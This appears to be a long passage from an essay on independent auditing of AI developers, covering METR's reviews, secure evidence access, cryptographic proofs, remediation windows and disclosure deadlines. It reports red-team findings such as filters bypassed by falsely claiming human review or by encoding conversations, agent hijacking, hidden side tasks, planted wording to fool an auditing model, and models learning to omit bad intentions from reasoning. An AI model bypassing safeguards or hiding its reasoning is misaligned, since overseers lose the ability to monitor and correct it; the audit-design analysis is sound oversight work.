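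METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a much richer package than the one for gpt-oss. Anthropic shared the full report, a critical review by an internal team, sample data from its alignment tests of the models, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Claude Opus 4 was below one of the company's danger thresholds. METR also sent a questionnaire and asked for more detail on five points.

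One of the five led to an important correction. Claude models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic relies partly on that text to spot bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure in training had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR doesn't allege dishonesty, and Anthropic seems to have been mistaken about how it had trained its own model.

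METR agreed with the report's main conclusion but said it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer models. Those estimates supported the argument that the newer models were not dramatically more capable than older ones.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points. After Anthropic revised its text, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. It also withdrew some objections because of private explanations. For example, METR had asked why the model now refused less often to help with safety research. Anthropic explained the cause in confidence, and METR's review states only that METR is satisfied. Anthropic also admitted privately that one published experiment, on the model's ability to carry out hidden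 side tasks, had methodological problems and probably overstated that ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability but slightly more worried about errors in the other experiments.

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether the model could, with modest improvements, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic wrote that none believed it met the threshold.

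The system card for the same model added that three of the employees had at first said this was likely and two that it was already possible, and that Anthropic had gone back to all five. METR could learn this much by comparing documents, and its March review stated that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. In fact, one had never answered the question directly, so the correct count was 15 negative answers and one missing. METR had repeated Anthropic's error because it was working from the company's summary. It discovered the mistake only through correspondence with Anthropic, as METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains.

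METR also obtained the survey questions, which mattered more than the miscount. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the response of an employee who put the chance at 45% would have counted as evidence of safety.

METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of outside evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. A reviewer without that evidence could only have reported that the argument was too weak, which is still useful and perhaps the best result a document review can deliver.

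Anthropic could have vetoed publication of both the March review and the review of the February risk report, but it didn't. METR has since obtained better terms. The companies that participated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve the public text.

### Checking what the developer wrote

METR would not have received the corrections about training pressure or the missing survey answer under a strictly fixed package, because it got both by asking for more information. One remedy is to allow a limited number of follow-up questions in addition to the fixed list. This keeps most of the predictability, because the developer would know roughly how many questions to expect, though not what they would be.

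Sampling is another remedy. Along with the access policy, the package could let the auditor pick 30 accounts at random and see their permissions. This exposes very little, and a company can't prepare for it by polishing a document. Brundage and colleagues suggest random samples of logs and systematic comparisons between a company's public and private documents. They present these as safeguards for the highest levels of assurance, which seems too cautious, since neither requires new technology. However, an auditor who samples 30 accounts out of 3,000 would probably miss a single forgotten account.

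A statement of completeness covers documents that the auditor doesn't know exist. METR, for example, sent Anthropic a questionnaire with ten assumptions and asked the company to confirm or reject each with a short explanation. One assumption was that researchers knew of nothing essential for judging the model's dangerous capabilities that METR had not seen. METR also asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. The mistaken answer about training pressure came from this questionnaire, so a statement of completeness is only as reliable as the company's knowledge of itself. METR was unable to publish the answers. If a named executive had to sign each answer, the company would presumably check more beforehand.

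Interviews can test those answers. Anthropic posted an open call on its internal chat system for staff with relevant knowledge, and allowed METR to contact the volunteers and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. One interview gives only limited support to a report on several models. An AAL-2 audit would include interviews across the safety, security, policy and engineering teams.

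Fixed document packages work poorly if a developer can leave something out without penalty. Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, with an arbitrator for disputes. A developer that refused to hand over its incident log would then get a worse report than one that handed over an embarrassing log. The rule doesn't help with omissions the auditor never notices. For those, they rely on employees to come forward, with protected channels for whistleblowers and cash rewards. The White House accord has no penalties, so an auditor hired under it would have to write the consequences of a missing document into its own contract.

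## Secure access to material outside the package

A sample of 30 accounts would probably miss the contractor's. To find it reliably, an auditor has to compare all 3,000 accounts with a list of the people who still work for the company. Nobody at the company has made that comparison, so the result isn't in the package. The developer has good reason to keep both lists off an auditor's laptop.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, acknowledges that documentation represents "intended designs rather than operational implementations". An auditor who wants to see what happens in practice needs a way to examine the evidence without taking it away.

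### Confidentiality contracts and clean teams

A non-disclosure agreement is the cheapest protection. The auditor promises to use what it sees only for the audit, and the developer can sue if the auditor breaks that promise. To work as a security measure, the agreement also needs terms on who may see the material, where they may store it, how soon they must report a breach and when they must delete their copies.

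Such an agreement makes people more careful and discourages deliberate leaks, but it does little about a hacker who breaks into the auditor's network. It is also weak once a secret is out, since a court can award damages for a leaked training method but can't erase what a competitor has learned.

For more sensitive material, the auditor can set up a clean team, a small vetted group that sees the raw evidence and passes on only its conclusions. Companies planning a merger use clean teams so that their sales staff don't learn each other's prices before the deal closes. In an AI audit, it might work like this:

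1. The auditor proposes two or three people, who disclose their past employers and investments and agree not to join a rival developer for a set period.
2. The developer may object to a person, but only for a stated reason such as a conflict of interest.
3. The team goes through the account list and the logs.
4. It writes down its answer, for example that a former contractor's account can still copy the weights.
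5. The developer checks the answer for secrets, and the rest of the auditor's staff work from it.

With a clean team, a thief has two or three people to bribe or hack instead of twenty, but the team's colleagues can't check its work. METR repeated Anthropic's error about the employee survey because it was working from a summary, and an auditor that relies on its clean team's summary takes a similar risk. At least two team members should therefore examine the evidence separately. The limit on the developer's objections to team members also matters, because a developer with an unlimited veto could remove whoever asks the most awkward questions.

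### Reading rooms, test environments and expiring logins

In a supervised reading room, auditors can read the records only on the developer's premises, on computers with no network connection. They leave their phones and laptops outside and take notes, which the developer may check before the auditors leave. This prevents auditors from emailing the wrong file by mistake, and a break-in at the auditor would expose only the notes. US courts use a similar arrangement in patent cases when one company's experts have to inspect another's source code.

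Checking records by hand is slow, though. To compare 3,000 accounts with a staff list, auditors need search tools on the room's computers and probably their own scripts, which the developer will want to inspect first. The supervisor also sees which files the auditors open. If the auditors spend a morning on contractors' accounts, someone could change those accounts by the afternoon without telling them. To prevent this, the developer can make a fixed copy of the records before the auditors arrive and choose a supervisor from outside the team under audit.

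*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025), a paper on evaluators who look inside a model, calls on-site work the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". But METR has placed a tester inside Anthropic, so on-site work is possible at least on a small scale.

A company-hosted test environment lets auditors work from their own offices. The developer uses its own servers to host an isolated copy of a system, such as a model with its safety filters or a searchable copy of the access logs. Auditors log in, run their tests, and export the results through a checkpoint that blocks large files. The weights stay inside the company, and the developer has a record of everything the auditors did.

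However, that record shows the developer the auditor's test questions, which the developer could use to prepare its next model. The auditor also has to trust that the copy matches the real system. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that an outside evaluator cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one the company serves. Logs are easier to check, because the auditor can make a failed login attempt on the real system at a time it chooses and then look for it in the copy.

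Time-limited interfaces give the narrowest access. The developer issues each auditor a personal login. The login permits only certain requests, up to a daily limit, and stops working on a fixed date. This guards against stolen logins and against access that outlives the audit, both of which appear in the RUSI matrix. The contractor's account illustrates the risk of having no expiry date, and an auditor's login could pose the same risk.

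Expiry dates can also cut an investigation short. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators still get days rather than weeks to examine a model. Security doesn't require a short audit, since the developer can renew a login every week until the work is done.

### Trusted execution environments

All of these arrangements require one party to trust another with readable data. A trusted execution environment reduces the need for that trust. It is an isolated part of a processor that encrypts its own memory, so even the computer's owner can't read the data while a program is running.

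When the program starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key that nobody can extract. Any change to the code would change the fingerprint, so the auditor and the developer each check that it matches the fingerprint of the code they agreed on. If it does, they send in their data, encrypted so that only this environment can open it. The program then runs and releases only the output that the agreed code allows.

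The method also hides the auditor's test questions from the developer, who might otherwise train a model to pass them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that protects both these questions and the developer's model weights. The auditor loads its test code and questions, the developer loads its model, and the environment publishes one overall score with a signed statement of which model and test produced it. Customers can later check that they are using the model that received the score.

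The prototype ran on Amazon's cloud with a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers compressed to fit. They tested it on 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic language. The compressed model scored 51.4% on the knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model running on a graphics chip.

Processing 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $5.80 inside the environment, $2.61 on an ordinary processor without protection and $0.12 on the graphics chip. At the paper's prices, the protected environment cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper's introduction gives the ratio as 21.7, but that is for the unprotected processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to about five times, though in 2025 they also noted that a protected model could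 not be spread over several such chips, as the largest models require.

Both sides still have to trust the company that makes the hardware, here Amazon. Researchers have found ways to extract secrets from such environments, for example by watching side effects of the computation or tampering with how the memory is addressed. Running the same audit on several makers' hardware would let each reader choose which maker's signature to trust. But it would also put the secrets in several environments, and a breach of any one would be enough to leak them.

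### The "auditor in a box"

A simple program can score a benchmark, but it can't read a company's emails and judge whether managers skipped a safety test. The "auditor in a box" scheme therefore puts a language model inside the protected hardware and has it read the private data. The model is an open one, so both sides can download a copy and see how it behaves. An audit would go as follows:

1. The auditor and the developer write a plan that sets out the inputs, every piece of code, every prompt to the model and the form of the output. Both sign it.
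2. The hardware proves that it is running the agreed software.
3. The developer sends in its records in encrypted form.
4. The model and the code carry out the plan.
5. A filter checks the result and releases only what the plan allows, which may be a single yes or no.
6. If the developer thinks the model has flagged something by mistake, it can appeal by correcting the data or proposing a second question that would clear it up. The model judges the appeal inside the box, and a public log records rejected attempts, so that a developer can't keep rewording its data until the flag goes away without anyone noticing.

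Suppose an auditor wants to know whether anyone who has left the company can still copy the weights. The developer supplies the account list and staff records, and the auditor receives only the answer, "yes". The auditor has a finding without seeing any names, and the developer can then search for the account.

A yes-or-no answer limits what can leak in one run, but the leaks can add up over many runs. An auditor who could ask freely might next ask whether the account is in the first half of the list, then whether it is in the first quarter, and so on. Twelve such questions would pick out one account among 3,000. The plan should therefore limit the number of runs as well as the form of the answers.

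The scheme suits questions that an auditor wants to ask repeatedly. METR's question about training pressure, which Anthropic answered incorrectly, is a good example because the practice could change with every new model. An auditor with inside access could work out which training records would reveal it, turn the question into a plan and get one yes-or-no answer every week. The auditor would still have to return occasionally to check that the plan was being used on the real training system's records and that the developer wasn't following the same practice elsewhere.

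So far there is only a public demonstration, with open code. It runs complete plans on real protected hardware, using a 31-billion-parameter open model. In its example, a user uploads her chat messages and an AI company may ask only what share of them concern work, so the company gets totals but no text. The demonstration isn't secure, because anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data, and nobody with a motive to break it has tried. It shows that the parts work together, but not that a frontier developer's records would be safe in it or that the model would read them correctly.

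A finished version would still depend on trust in several ways. The hardware has the weaknesses described above. A developer can also trick the model by practising on an identical copy until it finds wording that, when hidden in a document, makes the model answer "no". The designers suggest choosing among several models at random when the plan runs, and letting each side add a secret filter that looks for such tricks. This would help, but the filters add code that the other side can't inspect.

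The choice of question matters at least as much. "Can any former employee copy the weights?" would get a truthful "no", because the contractor who can copy them was never an employee. Someone has to know the company well enough to ask about contractors, so the box can't replace an auditor who has seen how the company works.

The most serious problem is that the inputs may not be authentic. The hardware's signature proves which code ran, but not that the developer supplied the real account list. A developer could delete one line from the list before uploading it and still receive a valid clean result. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* treats verifying inputs as a separate task from keeping them private. The auditor could watch staff export the list from the live system, or the developer could record a fingerprint of its logs every day so that nobody could alter old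 entries unnoticed. Both methods bring back some ordinary on-site auditing.

### Proofs about which model ran

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the hardware for the narrow question of which model produced a reply. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs. A developer could commit to a model by publishing something like a fingerprint of its weights, and later prove that this model produced a given reply. This would largely settle whether customers get the same model the auditor tested. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

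Two systems from November 2026 work on large models. Anthropic built FlashProve with outside researchers, and Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a competitor.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them in use for each token | About 32 billion parameters |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
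| Computing time, compared with running the model | About 72 times, or 94 under heavy load | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | About 19 seconds on one processor core |

The overheads have different baselines, so they don't show which system is faster. A Sable proof costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. An auditor could easily afford to spot-check a few thousand replies, but proving every reply would multiply a developer's computing bill.

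By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after a given stretch of text. Solberg notes that an optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard, and that a reply that has been cut short still passes, as a shorter reply. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, but about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public.

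Both systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which changes its behaviour a little. Sable's version of one model picks a different next token from the original about 14% of the time, and FlashProve's version of its model differs at 7% to 9% of positions. The developer would have to serve the altered version to customers for the proof to apply to its product.

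FlashProve's designers used a computer proof checker to prove that its protocol is sound and hides the weights. However, Pogorelec reports that they don't promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code match, and that the software that produces the proofs has no formal verification.

Proofs about training are further behind. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tests models of up to 13 billion parameters. At that size, the steps it covers take about 131 seconds for a 512-token sample, and training a large model involves trillions of tokens. An auditor could not use any of this work to find the contractor's account, because a proof about a computation contains no information about who has access to the files.

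### How the developers describe outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum describes three reasons for its members to bring in outsiders. Some outsiders verify the company's work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or checking whether its conclusions follow from its evidence. METR's reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic were mostly of this kind. Others test the model with their own methods, including deliberate attacks on its safeguards. Outsiders may also provide expertise the company lacks, such as in biosecurity. But people who help design a company's tests are badly placed to judge them afterwards.

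The Forum wants assessors to follow strict data-handling rules, sign confidentiality agreements and control who can see what. Assessors should show they can do this before they get access. The Forum also says they should receive "only the minimum information necessary" and the developer should protect its training data and weights. It wants stronger assurances from assessors who work with a version of a model that has fewer safeguards, which seems right, since a stolen copy of that version would be more dangerous.

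The report says that repeating a test can reveal, among other things, errors in the company's original work, but that exact repetition may be infeasible when it would expose company secrets or depends on infrastructure the company can't share securely. This is a fair objection to sending the infrastructure to the assessor, but a weak one to letting the assessor run the test on the company's own machines. The Forum itself lists secure testing environments among the things the field still has to develop.

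The report describes approaches that member companies have used or considered, so a reader can't tell which company uses which approach. It also doesn't cover broader auditing or checks of legal compliance, so its conditions were not written for an audit of a whole company.

### Which conditions are proportionate

A developer can deny access in practice without formally refusing it. It can ask a small nonprofit to prove its "security readiness" without naming a standard, then judge each answer insufficient. It can insist on sharing only the minimum necessary information, although an auditor often can't show that it needs a record before seeing what the record contains. It can also approve every request so slowly that the model is on sale before the audit starts. If some developers did this, it would lead to the uneven access that Charnock and colleagues describe, but overworked security teams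 and rushed releases could also cause it.

A condition on access is easier to defend if it addresses a specific risk and still lets the auditor reach its own conclusion. Conditions should also vary with the material.

| Material | Proportionate condition | Condition that goes too far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | The auditor works on site or through an interface and makes no copies | The auditor may not check which model it is testing |
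| Account lists and access logs | The auditor searches them on the company's machines and takes away only its findings | The company runs the searches and reports the answers |
| Transcripts with hazardous answers | A vetted clean team reads them and takes no quotations out | Outsiders see only the score |
| Internal messages about safety | An ordinary confidentiality agreement, with junior employees' names left out of the notes | The same vetting and hardware as for the weights |

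Most of the conditions that go too far make the auditor rely on the developer's word instead of observing directly, which defeats the purpose of looking beyond the package. The extra protection for internal messages goes too far because it delays the audit and prevents very little harm, since those messages are more likely to embarrass the company than to help a thief.

Deadlines would make stalling easier to see, so the contract could give the developer five working days to answer each request. It could also list the security requirements before the audit begins and require the developer to offer another way of seeing the same evidence whenever it refuses a request. If the developer offers no alternative, the auditor can record the refusal and the reason given. For example, a developer might reasonably say that its account list is too sensitive for the auditor's laptops, but it would struggle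 to justify refusing to let anyone view the list in a locked room.

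## Time to repair findings before a report is final

If the auditor searches the account list in that locked room and finds that the contractor's account can still copy the model's weights, the developer should switch the account off the same day. How the auditor then reports the problem depends on the contract, which may promise the developer a "review and remediation period" without specifying how to report a finding that the developer repairs during it.

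That phrase could refer to any of three practices:

- In a draft review, the developer points out errors and asks the auditor to take out secrets.
- Under delayed publication, the auditor keeps the finding but holds the report back until the developer has made the repair or a deadline has passed.
- Under repair before finality, the developer fixes the problem while the report is still a draft, and the auditor leaves the finding out of the final version.

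### One finding, three records

Say the auditor sends its draft on 1 March, reporting that the account has been open for two years and can copy the weights of three models. The developer switches the account off on 4 March, the auditor retests on 11 March, and the final report is due on 1 April.

| Practice | What the developer can influence | What the final report contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft review | Facts and secret details | The finding, with "three models" corrected to two |
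| Delayed publication | When readers get the report | The finding, with the dates of discovery, repair and retest |
| Repair before finality | Whether the finding appears at all | Nothing about the account |

If the developer can repair findings before the report is final, the auditor could write that no former worker's account can copy the weights. That would be true on 1 April but would have been false for the previous two years. A customer who wants to know whether somebody might have taken the weights last summer would not find out from the report, and neither would the board if it received only the final version. Brundage and colleagues mention this gap, noting that public information rarely shows whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

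A draft review can also give the developer time to repair findings before the report is final, even if nobody intended it to. Suppose the draft reports an account that the developer removed after the test. The developer could then tell the auditor that the draft is inaccurate because no such account exists, which is true by then but wasn't when the auditor ran the test. The contract can prevent this by limiting corrections to the facts as they stood on the day of the test.

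### Retesting, then deleting or closing

The auditor shouldn't take the developer's word that the account is gone. A proper retest would go further than trying the old password:

1. The auditor tries to log in with the contractor's account and confirms that it can't.
2. It searches the full list again for other people who have left, since whatever went wrong with one account probably went wrong with several.
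3. It finds out why nobody switched the account off, and checks that the new procedure worked for somebody who left recently.
4. It searches the logs for signs that anyone used the account to copy the weights.

The log search is still necessary after the hole is closed, because a repair doesn't undo a theft. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack*, about a 2026 flaw in the website software WordPress, quotes a researcher at the security firm watchTowr who urged site owners to look for new administrator accounts and malicious plug-ins even if they had patched. A developer that keeps its logs for only 90 days can't rule out a theft from the year before. In that case the auditor can close the finding about the account, but should record that nobody knows whether a thief used it.

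After a successful retest, the auditor can delete the finding or mark it closed. A closed entry needs very little detail. It might state that a former contractor's account could copy the weights for two years, that the company disabled the account three days after hearing about it, and that the auditor retested a week later and found no other accounts with that access. This information helps a customer or regulator assess the company's security without helping a thief. METR's review of the gpt-oss tests similarly lets readers see the original recommendations and which ones OpenAI adopted.

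Developers have a fair objection to keeping closed findings in the report. A company with a thorough auditor will have a longer list than a company with a careless one, and readers may penalize it for the more thorough audit. Listing each finding's severity and time to repair would help, though probably not enough for readers who only count the findings.

Some details also remain dangerous after the developer fixes the problem. Wording that gets past one developer's safeguards may work on a competitor's model too, so the auditor should still keep the exact wording out of the report.

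### Arguments over the window

The strongest reason to give a developer time for repairs before a report is final is that publishing an unrepaired weakness reveals it to attackers. This is hardly a risk with the contractor's account, since the repair takes minutes and the report takes weeks, but it becomes one when the repair is slow, as when a developer has to retrain a safety filter.

A repair window can also make developers more cooperative, because staff have less reason to delay handing over logs if they know they will have time to fix any problems the auditor finds in them. The window starts with the draft, so repairs can begin before anyone has agreed on the wording of the conclusions. The auditor should report severe findings to the developer without waiting for the draft.

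All of this supports delaying publication of a finding but doesn't require deleting it from the report. The argument for deletion is that a developer has a stronger reason to repair an embarrassing finding if the repair keeps it out of the report. But the same developer has less reason to look for problems before the audit, since it can wait for the auditor to find them and then fix them without harming its reputation.

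Deleting findings from the report also hides weak practice. One forgotten account might be bad luck, but if an auditor finds forgotten accounts three years in a row and deletes the finding each time, readers will see three clean reports and not learn that the company can't keep track of who has access. The next auditor, who may come from another firm, won't know to check for the problem.

Patches often treat a symptom and leave its cause in place. For example, disabling a former employee's account doesn't add the missing step to the procedure for departing staff. A hard deadline can make this problem worse because it favors the quick fix.

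During the repair period, the developer may keep selling the product or release a new one. If the report is delayed but the release is not, customers will be using a system that the auditor knows is faulty. The contract can address this by listing which kinds of unrepaired findings should delay a release, although the developer has an incentive to keep that list short.

### The odds that someone else finds it

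Until a company fixes a flaw that auditors have found, someone else outside the company may discover it too. If the chance of this is *p* each day, and the days are independent, the chance that it happens within *n* days is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an illustrative rate of 0.5% a day, the chance of discovery within 30 days is 1 − 0.995³⁰, or about 14%.

| Days unrepaired | Chance at 0.5% a day | Chance at 2% a day |
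| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 3% | 13% |
| 30 | 14% | 45% |
| 60 | 26% | 70% |
| 90 | 36% | 84% |
| 365 | 84% | More than 99% |

The risk depends on how many days the developer takes to repair a flaw, not on the length of the window. A developer that repairs a flaw on day 3 of a 90-day window runs a risk of about 1.5%. Long windows are dangerous mainly because people tend to use the time they are given.

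AI has probably raised the daily chance that someone else finds an unrepaired flaw. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that language models have made attackers faster at finding and exploiting flaws, and have made it more likely that several parties discover the same one. Her team at Google, Project Zero, looks for unknown flaws in widely used software and now finds several a week in products where it used to find a few a year. If the daily chance has risen from 0.5% to 2%, leaving a flaw unrepaired for a week is now about as risky as leaving it for a month used to be.

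The rate also depends on the flaw. Anyone with a customer account can search for ways past a public model's safeguards, and can use another model to automate the search. An attacker needs the password or a way into the network before they can exploit the contractor's account. Nobody has published a rate for either flaw, so readers can use the table to compare windows but not to predict a break-in.

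### Deadlines for software flaws

Software security researchers have decades of experience with delayed publication, which they call coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes later, so that the maker has time to repair it. People in the field have long disagreed about what to do if the maker never repairs the flaw.

From 2021, Project Zero gave makers 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. If they repaired it in time, Project Zero waited another 30 days so that users could install the update. Its *90+30 policy* also allowed a 14-day grace period if a repair was nearly ready, and cut the 90 days to seven if attackers were already using the flaw.

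In November 2026 the team replaced this with a simpler rule. It now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the maker has repaired it. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The team dropped the extra time for installing updates because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Flaws under active attack still follow a separate, faster policy.

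Silvanovich reports that software makers objected to an immediate cut in the deadline. They argued that publishing before they could respond would expose users, and that makers might rush to fix flaws with deadlines while neglecting worse flaws that had none. They also warned that some makers might decide they couldn't meet the deadline and stop trying. Project Zero therefore phased in the change. These objections apply to AI audits too, especially the one about priorities, since a developer's security staff will also have problems to fix that no auditor has found.

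Two features of the policy transfer less well to audits. Project Zero no longer bases its decision on whether a flaw is fixed, because settling that question often took several exchanges with the maker and the team has too many flaws to keep doing it. An auditor with a few dozen findings at one company doesn't have that problem. Project Zero can also threaten to publish because the makers didn't hire it, whereas an auditor may have signed away that right.

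The other difference favours audits. Attackers can study a software maker's patch to find the flaw it fixes, but a developer that repairs a flaw on its own servers ships nothing to customers, so the repair reveals little. This advantage disappears for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies.

Project Zero also has a way to record a flaw publicly without revealing its details. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team would publish, within about a week of reporting a flaw, the maker's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires. The public would then know about the deadline and could check later what happened.

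AI developers now report security flaws to others as well as receive reports about their own. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* introduces a policy for reporting flaws that the company's systems find in other organisations' software. One of those flaws became the most visible test of a repair window so far.

### The PHP emergency

Most websites run on the programming language PHP. In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab carried out PHP's first outside security audit in years. The auditors found 27 vulnerabilities but rated the code positively, according to heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*.

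While repairing one of the 27, a PHP developer noticed signs of another problem in how the language handles running out of memory. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes what followed. Someone suggested that attackers might be able to exploit the problem, but nobody found a way. Every possible repair had a drawback, such as breaking older programs or requiring changes to many extensions that other people maintain. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a repair, so the work stopped and restarted for months, a delay the Foundation calls "a structural failure".

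There was no deadline. The problem had come up during a repair and was not one of the auditors' findings, so no outsider was waiting for an answer either.

In August 2026 it turned out that a stranger could use the flaw to run code on a web server without logging in.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 August | The security firm Calif reports the flaw, and OpenAI independently reports the same cause | 0 |
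| 24 August | A third company, Wiz, reports another way to exploit it | 13 |
| 17 October | First known attempt to exploit the flaws | 67 |
| 20 October | The flaws' catalogue numbers circulate online, and Calif posts a video of its attack by mistake | 70 |
| 21 October | The PHP project releases the repair, a day earlier than planned | 71 |

Calif and OpenAI reported the same cause on the same day, which casts doubt on the constant rate assumed in the calculation above. A flaw may go unnoticed for two years until several groups find it within two weeks because they have all just got better tools. An auditor who finds a flaw with a new model should assume that others are running the same search.

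The leak came in stages. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the catalogue numbers appeared on forums at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, with the wrong severity score and no technical details. Calif's video followed about five hours later, and copies spread after the firm deleted it. Then Chainguard, a company that had received the patch early so that it could prepare its users, published software containing the repair before the official release. This let attackers study the repair while almost everybody else waited for it. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Chainguard did not respond to Greig's questions about the early publication.

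The PHP project couldn't release the update immediately because distributors were still packaging it and many users would have had no easy way to install it. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

The first known attack attempt came three days before the leak, so the leak did not cause it. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) attributes that observation to Amazon. It is unclear whether the attacker found the flaw independently or heard about it from one of the many people who knew. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out ("PHP2Shell" is the nickname for the pair of flaws).

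Project Zero's 90-day deadline, counted from 11 August, would have fallen on 9 November, 19 days after the repair. Under the 60-day rule, the details would have come out on 10 October, 11 days before a repair existed. A tighter deadline might have sped up the work, but the Foundation's whole security staff had treated it as the top priority since August, eventually working through weekends and around the clock. A 60-day deadline would probably have done harm, because the flaw was so deep and so many people run the software. In 2024, though, almost any deadline would have been better than none.

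*PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that by 19 November the project had patched seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete earlier fix for PHP2Shell. An auditor who had marked the finding closed on the day of the release would have been wrong, even though skilled people had spent ten weeks on the repair and several outside firms knew about the flaw.

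### Repairs during government testing

The best public record of AI developers fixing problems found by outsiders comes from 2025, when two government bodies tested OpenAI and Anthropic products. They were CAISSI (then called CAISI), the US Commerce Department's centre for AI testing and standards, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and found two flaws. They seemed useless to an attacker at first because of other protections, but the testers then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI repaired the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working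 with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

Repair within one business day shows that a 90-day window would be far too long for some findings. But that time was for conventional software flaws on the company's own servers, which are among the easiest to repair quickly.

UK AISI's work on safeguards against biological misuse took longer. It began in May and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked again, with meetings roughly every week. The testers produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and it retrained parts of its filters. OpenAI doesn't say how long any repair took or how many vulnerabilities remained open when the products launched.

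The people who found the flaw also tried to break the repair, which is the best kind of retesting. OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the whole system substantially stronger as a result, and that by the end a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings along the way.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how extensive repairs were, but not how long they took. Government testers found that they could get past an early filter by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the text, and Anthropic patched this. When they encoded a harmful conversation so that the filter couldn't recognise it, Anthropic redesigned the safeguard to deal with the whole class of attack. The redesign presumably took much longer than the patch, so a single deadline for both would have favoured patching.

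Both companies published their accounts on 12 September 2025, after the repairs they describe, so the result for the public was close to delayed publication. But the developers wrote the accounts and chose the examples themselves, and both NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, and UK AISI referred readers to the companies' posts for the details. The companies would have been unlikely to include a finding they had failed to repair or had repaired badly.

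There is also no obvious place to record many of these flaws. Software flaws get a number in a public catalogue called CVE, which is why the PHP flaws had numbers that could leak. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* excludes jailbreaks and sends reports of them through other channels. So OpenAI could create a permanent public entry for a flaw in the software around a model, but not for a jailbreak that reliably gets the same model to help with a pathogen.

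In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to fill this gap. They want researchers to report AI flaws on a standard form, and developers to accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise not to sue people who investigate in good faith. They also want shared infrastructure for sending each report to everyone it affects, because a flaw in one company's model often exists in others. This last proposal matters most for a remediation window. An auditor that tells only its client leaves other developers exposed after the client repairs its own model, but telling all of them means more people know about the flaw before anyone has repaired it, which can go wrong, as it did in the PHP leak.

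### The twelve-month rule in accounting

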